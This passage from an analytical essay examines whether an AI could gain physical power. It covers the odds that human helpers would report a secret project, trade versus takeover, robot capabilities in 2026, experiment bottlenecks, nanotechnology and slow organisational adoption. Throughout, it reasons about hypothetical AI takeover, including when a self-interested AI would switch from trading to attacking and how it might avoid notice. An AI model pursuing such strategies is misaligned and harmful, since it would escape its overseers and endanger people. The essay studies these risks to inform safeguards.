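The first 2 comes from studies in which the best workers at a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. But some of that difference comes from strength, talent and practice, which an earpiece can't supply. Good instruction can also fail. James Ross watched his guides build snow houses but never mastered the technique.

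The factor of 3 is based on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Good planning is only one possible reason. Top firms may also have newer machines, better locations or customers who will pay more for the brand, and advice alone would not give other firms these advantages. This factor may also include some of the same gains as the first, because well-run firms get more out of their workers.

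The last factor of 2 depends on large numbers of office workers moving to manual jobs once AI can do their old ones. They would need training and, more importantly, equipment, since two people sharing one crane do not lift twice as much as one. In a common economic formula in which machines account for a third of output, doubling the number of workers without adding machines multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

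Because the estimate multiplies its factors, modest cuts to each one greatly reduce the total. With factors of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6, output rises 3.6-fold instead of tenfold. That increase would still be extraordinary and would need no new robots. Sotala noted that some of the groundwork already exists in Amazon warehouses, whose software decides where goods go and tells workers where to find them.

But for a gain this large, employers almost everywhere would have to consent, and probably workers too, many of whom would dislike wearing a camera on their chest. Forethought accepts that the pace would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. The gain would also be one-time, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work. The extra output would belong to the factory owners, so an AI could use it for its own purposes only if they failed to notice or had stopped checking.

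### Who would notice?

Many takeover stories depend on large secret projects. In a reply to Karnofsky, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would build an army. He concluded that anyone other than a state who tried this would "get noticed and stopped". A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the person in charge. The AI would have to recruit skilled workers, who would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and people would notice the shipping.

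The number of people matters a great deal here. If each helper has a probability *q* of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* helpers does so is (1 − *q*)^*n*:

| Chance that each helper reports | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |

Lee's objection is therefore very strong if the AI would need a secret army, but fairly weak if ten people could do the job. It also depends on the helpers knowing something they could report. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. But a government protected the project from awkward questions, and Soviet spies still infiltrated it.

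Other critics of takeover stories doubt that an AI could hold a large following together. Napoleon and Genghis Khan relied on personal presence and a record of victories, which an AI communicating by text would find hard to match. It could use a human front man, but then it would depend on his loyalty and survival. If it relied on money instead, governments could freeze its accounts. These critics also object that writers often define a superintelligence as having social skills without explaining how it would acquire them. The persuasion experiments have partly answered this objection, at least for short conversations. But Luna struggled to manage a handful of people, and the experiments have not shown that an AI can manage thousands for years.

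Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that civil wars often have warning signs too, yet people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. A report to the police helps only if the police take it seriously, and an AI whose owner profits from it may have influential defenders.

Lee does think an AI could be very dangerous if people put it in charge of everything. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and other vital systems. This seems right, but it requires owners and governments to keep refusing authority to systems that may do the job better and more cheaply than people, even while their competitors grant it.

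### Trading instead of fighting

An AI that can get what it wants by trade has less reason to fight. Sotala describes two versions of this argument. Vinding holds that an AI would need the abilities of human society as a whole before it could destroy that society, and that cooperating with people is the easiest way to get them. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues that the rest of the economy improves while one AI improves itself, so the AI does better to specialise in what it does best and buy everything else.

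Economists call the underlying principle comparative advantage, and it holds even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in one day an AI can produce 100 designs or, using clumsy machines, assemble 2 racks of servers, while a human team can produce 1 design or assemble 1 rack. The AI gives up 50 designs for each rack it builds, and the team gives up only 1. If the team trades racks to the AI for 10 designs each, both sides gain.

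This example shows why trading beats making everything oneself, but not that it beats taking the racks by force, which is the comparison that matters. Suppose an AI could get 10% of what it wants through peaceful trade, while a successful takeover would give it 100% and a failed one nothing. If it cared only about the average result, it should trade until its chance of a successful takeover passed 10%, and then attack. Different numbers would move the threshold, and an AI with modest aims might never reach it. But trade protects people less as the AI grows stronger, and trading is one way for it to do so.

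Hall thought the need for trade would eventually end. He imagined a community of AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to 5 billion within a decade, doubling about every seven months. If AIs thought a thousand times faster than people, a mental task that seemed to them to take another AI an hour would seem to take a human a month and a half, so they would soon prefer to deal with one another. Sotala notes that this would apply only to mental work, and that an AI might still order manufactured goods from humans. How long it would rely on them depends on how many people its power stations and chip factories need, and on how good robots become.

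### The example of Cortés and Pizarro

Some people who expect a fast takeover point to Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, the Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. The argument is that if such small groups could defeat empires of millions, perhaps an AI could take over too.

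Cortés and Pizarro both relied heavily on local allies. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, Cortés's allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, outnumbered his Spaniards many times over. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and peoples who resented Inca rule joined him. The newcomers did not need to win over everyone, because they found rivals who each hoped to use them against the other. This part of the analogy works well, since companies or governments competing over AI might behave similarly.

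The rest of the analogy supports the objection. The Spaniards brought ships, horses, steel and guns, and smallpox killed a great many of their opponents, including an Aztec emperor during the war. One commenter on Understanding AI observes that Europeans were not inherently smarter than the people they conquered, and that without their weapons they would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. Cortés could also get reinforcements from the Spanish colonies in the Caribbean. A new AI would have to get the equivalent of all this from the society it wanted to take over.

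The famous conquests are the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, equipped much like Cortés's. They found no powerful allies, lost contact with their ships and ran short of food. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later.

Helping Cortés was a reasonable choice for the Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, he survived because the Tlaxcalans took him in. They could have destroyed his force then, but they no longer had that option a few years later, when more Spaniards were arriving on every ship.

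## Could existing machines and laboratories give an AI physical reach?

An AI that could not get people to act for it might operate their machines instead, as the supercomputer does with the street lights in Gloor's example. As of late 2026, software controls much more than street lights, but people still work on site nearly everywhere to do what the machines cannot.

### What software can already operate

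| Place | What software already does | What people still do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Shares out computing work, adjusts cooling | Install machines, replace failed parts |
| Power grids | Opens and closes switches, balances supply and demand | Repair lines, transformers and power stations |
| Warehouses | Moves goods, picks many kinds of item | Deal with exceptions, bring some robots to their next job |
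| Factories | Welds and places parts by fixed programs | Do fiddly assembly, set up and repair machines |
| Roads and mines | Drives taxis in some cities and trucks in remote mines | Clean and repair the vehicles |
| Laboratories | Dispenses, mixes and measures samples | Prepare materials, fix faults |

*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Amazon has over a million robotic units and that companies such as Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving mining trucks. It found that robots do well where their surroundings are controlled or where small errors are tolerable. For example, a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

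Most factory robots repeat a programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on one car after another, and cannot perceive or decide anything. An AI that gained control of existing machines could mostly use them only for their intended purposes or for sabotage. With a welding arm, for example, it could weld car frames or spoil them, but it could not build a chip factory.

Sabotage can be easier to start than to sustain. In December 2015, hackers broke into the computer networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and restored power within hours by operating the breakers by hand.

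An AI might not need to break into such systems. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will willingly give AI control of them because doing so is profitable, as Google did when it let DeepMind's AI manage the cooling in its data centres. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team check every recommendation, while the other acts on them immediately and makes far more money. Going back would then be expensive, as it would have been with electricity by 1931. When Thomas Edison died that year, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so the government only asked people to dim their lights.

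Trading suits this argument unusually well because the decisions are frequent and the results are easy to measure. A grid operator gains less than a trader from a slightly faster decision and loses far more from a bad one. But the essay is right that people can come to depend on a system too much to switch it off. In the simple model of leverage, they would still be supplying *h* but would find it very hard to stop.

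### How good are robots in 2026?

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, writes that today's AI systems are "bottlenecked by their need for human hands". Humanoid robots could remove this limit, because a robot as skilled with its hands as a person could use almost any tool made for people.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to a Russian news report (Infox.ru, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000.

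Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites another Chinese report that put China's shipments above 40,000. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Denain and Rivière add that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much that is useful.

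At today's prices, some humanoid robots could pay for themselves within a year. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, 1X's Neo $20,000 and Figure's humanoid $130,000. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a $30,000 robot could earn back its price in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person, but today's robots are typically three to ten times slower. At a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day, a robot would do 35 hours of human work a week and take about 29 weeks to earn back its price. Many companies would still accept that if the robot did the job properly and did not wear out first.

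Success rates depend heavily on the task, as Rivière and Denain found in February 2026:

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Folding napkins | 99.4% | 60% |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% | A quarter |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About a fifth |
| Folding jeans and similar items | 75% | A tenth or less for jeans |
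| A set of hard household tasks, such as unlocking a door | 52% on average | About a fifth when using a key |

Small error rates add up over jobs with many steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will get through 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. A robot that can notice and correct its own mistakes needs less accuracy, as long as the mistakes don't break anything.

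Most of these robots had also trained on the task they demonstrated, and there was little evidence that they could handle new objects or places. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence are among the exceptions, having folded laundry and tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. But when a robot in Berkeley helped to assemble a simple IKEA shelf, a person put in all the screws. No robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC, a task similar to the work of data-centre technicians.

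There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots run between repairs. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots in factories* reports that Figure's robot worked ten-hour weekday shifts at BMW, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. That is about 25 weeks of shifts at 72 parts an hour. These totals don't show how often somebody had to repair the robot, so they don't measure its reliability.

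In his conversation with Cotra in Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee argues that repairs could determine whether humanoid robots are worth using at all. A robot would not be worth using if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Six years earlier, Lee had seen small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well but have spread slowly, which he attributes partly to the cost of maintaining them.

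### Are bodies or software holding robots back?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human skill depends on touch, which robots cannot learn from videos of people working. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

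Developers hope that enough data will solve the problem, as it did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that in those cases engineers already knew how to record what mattered. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. He also says nobody has built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

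Binder, by contrast, says hardware is not the bottleneck. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and they now perform surgery through robots. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, a device with two rigid fingers worked by a cable. If people can do skilled work through such simple devices, a good enough AI should be able to as well.

Both bodies of evidence are less clear than they look. The woman with numb fingertips could still light the match, though much more slowly than with normal touch. However, she could feel forces in the rest of her hand, and had spent a lifetime learning to use that hand. The amputees also have some feeling, because they can sense the pull of the cable through the harness. Binder's examples show that a crude hand can do a lot under skilled control, but not that an AI could learn such control without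 some sense of force.

Having people operate the same robots remotely would help show whether the body or the software is the limit. If a person can do a job through a robot and an AI cannot, the problem is the software. A little evidence of this kind comes from Loki Robotics, which has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months. Human operators had to take over in many unusual situations, so the bodies could evidently cope with at least some cases that the software could not handle. But cleaning needs less precision than assembling a motor, so the result might not carry over.

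Cotra also suspects that software is the bigger limit, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. She wonders whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, good hands are missing because nobody has found them profitable enough, not because nobody knows how to make them. Lee puts more weight on hands, reliability and repair costs, but he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

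According to Epoch AI, the largest robot models for handling objects in August 2025 used only about 1% as much computing in training as the leading AI models in other fields, even counting earlier training on text and images. The largest training effort specifically for robots that Epoch AI identified used about 10^23 calculations. The language model Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as many. Many of the companies that build strong robot models also build much larger language models, so they could presumably afford more computing. Epoch AI concludes that they lack enough suitable data to use it, and that hardware may also hold them back.

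People have written trillions of words that a language model can learn from, but they have recorded very little of what their hands feel and do. Better language models therefore don't automatically produce better robots. Amelia Michael points out that robot developers mostly use small language and vision models to understand commands and recognise objects, and these are already good enough for those tasks.

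This could change quickly if AI researchers, human or digital, found a way for AI to learn from much less data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that such a method would very likely work for physical tasks even if an AI invented it inside a data centre. The human brain, for example, evolved for hunting on the savannah but also learned string theory. The learning method itself could plausibly transfer, but a robot would still need some practice, and a hand without touch sensors would give it poor information to learn from.

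On balance, software looks like the larger limit for moving, sorting and carrying things, while robots' bodies matter more for fine assembly and for working without constant repairs. This affects how fast an AI could gain physical reach, because a company can send better software to every connected robot within hours, whereas better hands need new designs and factories. But even perfect software would have only tens of thousands of humanoids to run at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. They also estimate that the current supply of precision gears could support at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

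### Can thinking replace experiments?

An AI with enough robots could carry out plans that people already know will work. To invent new physical technology, it would also have to find out what works. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues that a more intelligent AI could choose better tests but could not skip testing.

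In Luuk's model, an agent chooses ideas to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* would work. With probability *β* it picks the best idea, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is therefore

*π* = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

Here *β* stands for intelligence, and a test takes the same time whoever chose it. Suppose that 5% of the ideas would work. An ordinary agent with *β* = 0.1 succeeds in 14.5% of its tests, and a superintelligent one with *β* = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5%, so it makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. This advantage approaches a maximum of 0.9/0.1, or 9, as good ideas become rarer.

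Luuk then simulated longer searches, in which agents could test some ideas only after others had succeeded. The pool held 100 real ideas and 900 useless ones, and the agents started with a tenth of the real ideas already confirmed. A digital test took 1 unit of time and a physical test took 100. In some searches, the agents also had to wait for permission before testing ten key ideas. The average times to finish were:

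| Type of search | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Perfect chooser (*β* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital, with permission delays | 146 | 52 | 50 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical, with permission delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

In the physical search without delays, the superintelligent agent was almost nine times as fast as the ordinary one. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units, because it still had to run about nine tests.

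How reassuring this is depends on how long a test takes. Nine tests in a row would take nine months if each lasted a month, but less than two weeks if each lasted a day. We can't learn from the simulation which is realistic. Luuk's examples are drugs, which can need years of clinical trials, and the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. These are unusually slow cases. Much of the time in a drug trial is spent on protecting patients, and a new electric motor doesn't need a clinical trial.

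The ninefold limit also depends on setting the ordinary agent's *β* to 0.1. If that *β* were 0.009, the limit would be 100. Nobody has measured *β* for human scientists, so the model doesn't give a real estimate of how much faster a superintelligence could work.

The agents in Luuk's model test one idea at a time, but an engineer can test dozens of design decisions together by building a prototype. If the prototype works, the engineer may not need to test each decision separately, though if it fails, the cause may be hard to find. Luuk acknowledges that the fixed length of a test is the model's strongest assumption. Better instruments could make later tests much faster, but somebody would first have to build them and check that they worked.

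On premise 3 of the objection, the argument shows that extra intelligence eventually stops helping when an invention depends on a long chain of slow tests. This supports the slow-start version. The argument is much weaker where tests are quick or the AI doesn't need to invent anything. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in software, and that an AI might cause a catastrophe by gaining control of an existing dangerous system.

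For that reason Luuk would rather restrict what AI systems can do than how intelligent they are. He describes an agent's impact as

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is relevant knowledge and *C* is control, meaning the actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow. Without control, every term is zero, as in Gloor's Stone Age. With full control, an agent has an impact even if it understands nothing. Luuk offers this as a way to keep track of the factors, not as a measured law.

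The simulated permission delays illustrate his point. In the digital search, they made the superintelligent agent about five times slower and the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower, because an agent that wastes few tests spends most of its remaining time waiting. The delays offer no protection if the agent can persuade somebody to waive them or find a way around them.

### Simulations and automated laboratories

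An AI could try to replace slow physical tests with computation. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of proteins, which had previously taken biologists a great deal of laboratory work to determine. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Where nobody has done such experiments, an AI would need a theory accurate enough to replace them and enough computing power to apply it.

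According to Rivière and Denain, robots that train in simulation transfer their skill at moving around to the real world more reliably than their skill at handling objects. Simulations reproduce rooms and obstacles well, but the forces between a hand and an object are harder to simulate accurately. An AI that relied on simulations would therefore progress faster on some physical tasks than on others, and it might not discover where its simulations were wrong until it built something.

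Automated laboratories still run physical experiments, but they run them faster. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, using the results of each round to design the next. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a standard method of producing proteins by 40%. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve some procedures. In 2025, AI systems that designed experiments often depended on people for all the laboratory work. That year the research organisation FutureHouse announced that its AI system Robin had identified an existing eye drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but human scientists carried out the experiments Robin proposed.

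The Ginkgo result is good evidence that an AI can reduce the number of rounds of testing by trying thousands of mixtures at once. As Luuk points out, though, this doesn't shorten each round, and it requires money, equipment and permission.

Improving a known process is also easier than inventing a new kind of machine. The laboratory already had the right equipment, and the AI could measure success with a single number. An invention may need equipment that no laboratory owns, and then the AI would have to wait for someone to build it.

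An AI might not need its own laboratory, because some companies let customers order experiments over the internet. Coefficient Giving lists these "cloud labs" among the things that need more safety research. A customer can use millions of dollars' worth of equipment without owning it, but the company can ask who the customer is and refuse the order.

### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

Atom-by-atom manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology, would make most of these obstacles irrelevant if an AI could develop it quickly. An AI with tiny machines that copied themselves using common materials would not need factories, long supply chains or humanoid robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes such machines as central to Yudkowsky's view of AI risk, in which a superintelligence might develop them within weeks without anyone noticing.

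The best argument that something like this is possible is that living cells already build complicated structures out of simple materials and copy themselves without a factory. Growth would also be fast. Suppose a machine as light as a bacterium, about 10^−12 grams, could copy itself every hour. With enough energy and raw material, its descendants would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or two and a half days.

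The dispute is mainly about how long it would take to design the first self-copying machine. Cells show that such machinery can exist, but evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to produce them, and they don't make computer chips. An AI could search far more cleverly than evolution, but it would be designing a system with huge numbers of interacting parts, and a small error in its predictions could stop the whole system from working. It would discover many such errors only through experiments.

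Cotra imagines an AI directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produced small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She finds it hard to rule out that superintelligent systems would reach self-sufficiency this way before ordinary robots did. Lee thinks that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way eventually, but that it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building an actual bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy.

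No one has the evidence to say how many tests a design would need. One that needed ten week-long tests in sequence could be ready within three months, while one that needed a hundred would take almost two years. Anyone who forecasts a takeover within weeks therefore has to assume both that nanotechnology is possible and that an AI could get it right with almost no testing.

An AI that couldn't build nanotechnology would have to use ordinary machinery. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* suggests that an AI could take control of one country and have robots build more robots there, which might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It admits that such a project would be hard to hide and easy to attack before it was finished. Nanotechnology would be much easier to hide, but a laboratory would still have to make the first machines. If that took several attempts, the staff would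 have more than one chance to ask what they were making.

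## Must organisations change before AI capability has large effects?

An invention can work perfectly and still make little difference for decades. Economists base a version of the bootstrapping objection on this fact. They argue that a technology brings large benefits only after people have rebuilt firms, laws and habits around it, so a new AI lacks leverage until it has a suitable organisation to work in. For example, a company can get excellent advice from an AI immediately and still need years to act on it.

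### Forty years of electric motors

The standard example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in a 1990 paper. Thomas Edison was selling electricity by the early 1880s, and motors were driving factory machines soon afterwards. Yet in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

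A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts and gears carried power from the shaft to the machines, sometimes to the floor above. Workers had to keep the engine running even to use a single machine. Many of the first owners to electrify kept this layout. Some replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. Others used "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. These early adopters spent a lot of money and were often disappointed with the savings.

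The big gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) explains that a factory without heavy overhead shafts could be a light, single-storey building, with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) concluded that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment.

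Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, manufacturing output grew over 5% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, compared with less than 1% a year faster over about the previous three decades. This productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper, attributes only about half of the acceleration to electric motors. Power from large regional stations had also become much cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had made workers more expensive, which gave owners a reason to use them better.

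The owners who waited had a good reason, since their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam mill costs $100 a day to run, while an electric mill costs $80 a day to run plus $30 a day for a new building. A firm without a factory has to pay for a building either way, so it chooses electricity at $110 a day over steam at $130. A firm that already owns a steam mill keeps it, because running it costs $100 a day and switching would cost $110. If the electric mill cost only $60 a day to run, both firms would choose it immediately. The delay therefore depends on how much better the new technology is, and an AI that could do most office work for a fraction of a salary might be far better than what it replaced.

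Sometimes adoption is slow because the technology is still too limited. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Rinehart (2026) describes how farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, while those in the Corn Belt took about two decades longer. Early tractors suited only a narrow range of jobs, and farmers elsewhere were waiting for a better machine. AI is improving much faster than tractors did.

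### The productivity J-curve

A firm spends money on reorganising before it earns any from the change, and official statistics omit much of what that money buys. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the result the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

If a firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a day moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10%, although those ten workers are producing something valuable that the statistics don't count. Two years later they return to their old jobs, and the firm makes 120 units a day. Measured productivity jumps by a third in a short time, from 90 to 120, but the firm is only a fifth more productive than it was at the start.

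So disappointing figures are weak evidence that a new technology has failed. But they aren't evidence that it will succeed either, because a firm that wasted two years on a useless redesign would see the same dip.

The economist Nicholas Bloom says that major technologies usually take more than ten years to substantially affect the whole economy. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, also cites his claim that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect in their first five years. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by that standard a large effect on productivity in 2026 would have been surprising.

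### How far has AI spread?

*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) notes that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. It cites a survey in which 55% of people in the United States said they used AI by August 2025.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary by survey. In a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) reports a figure of only about 18% at the end of 2025, based on US Census data. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the last two weeks, and its sample includes many small firms, which use AI less.

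Much of this use is light. The managers in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 80% said it had made no measurable difference to their firm's employment or productivity over three years.

Studies of particular tasks find much larger effects. Rinehart describes one in which 5,179 customer-support workers resolved 14% more problems per hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced improved by about 34%. In another, covering 7,137 workers at 66 firms, people who used an AI tool spent 31% less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. A worker can speed up their own email, but cutting meetings requires colleagues to change how they work too. These firms had in effect added AI without reorganising work around it.

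When AI speeds up one task, the firm gains less overall because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, three for writing software and seven for meetings, approvals and testing. If AI writes the software ten times as fast, the project still takes 7.3 weeks. Writing it instantly would save only about two more days. To save more, the firm has to change how it handles meetings, approvals and testing.

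People may also misjudge what AI does for them. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that US executives perceived larger gains from AI than the researchers could measure. In an experiment that Rinehart cites, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but it had made them 19% slower. They were using tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about today's models, but the programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect on their work is harder to dismiss.

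AI's effect on productivity in the economy as a whole is still small. US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a measure that excludes gains from running people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity had grown only 0.2% in a year. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, grouped industries by how much of their work AI could do. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries, but its trend in each group had changed little over time.

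Spending on AI has had clearer effects than using it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that data centres have pushed up the prices of memory chips and other goods enough to raise overall US inflation. Investors are betting on what AI will do later, so it can change the physical economy before it makes most businesses more productive.

### AI as normal technology

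The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general forecast on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not mean trivial. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject fast takeoff.

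Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on real patients. Hospitals that have bought a tool like this have good reason to test the next one slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the distinction between capability and power. They accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop it from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for example by limiting what each system may do and checking its work. Many writers on AI risk think that nobody could keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they focus on making sure it has the right goals. This is a dispute about premise 3 of the bootstrapping objection. Narayanan and Kapoor's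 position is less passive than the premise, though, because they think the gap between capability and power lasts only as long as people maintain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human and organisational change, more than AI capability, will set the pace at which society changes. This forecast does not depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they suggested that anyone drawn towards their view by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. By November 2026 they had gone further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still make the same forecast.

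Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking whether it could be removed. For instance, AI might discover drugs quickly, but the drugs might still need years of clinical trials. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it on computers. This is sensible, but it weakens their position as an argument for slow takeoff, because a bottleneck that capable people are working to remove may not last as long as history suggests.

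They say their main opponents think superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and they link to Dario Amodei's essay as an example. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose list of limits on intelligence includes the need for people's permission. In his terms, the marginal return to a better programmer in the ten-week project is almost zero until somebody changes the approvals. Amodei still thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Even this forecast, which many people find wildly optimistic, puts most of the benefits years after the arrival of very capable AI.

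### How Utah is loosening its rules

Permission can arrive in stages. On 5 October 2026 a pilot scheme began in Utah that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, which reported the scheme in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision changes as the number of patients grows:

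| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

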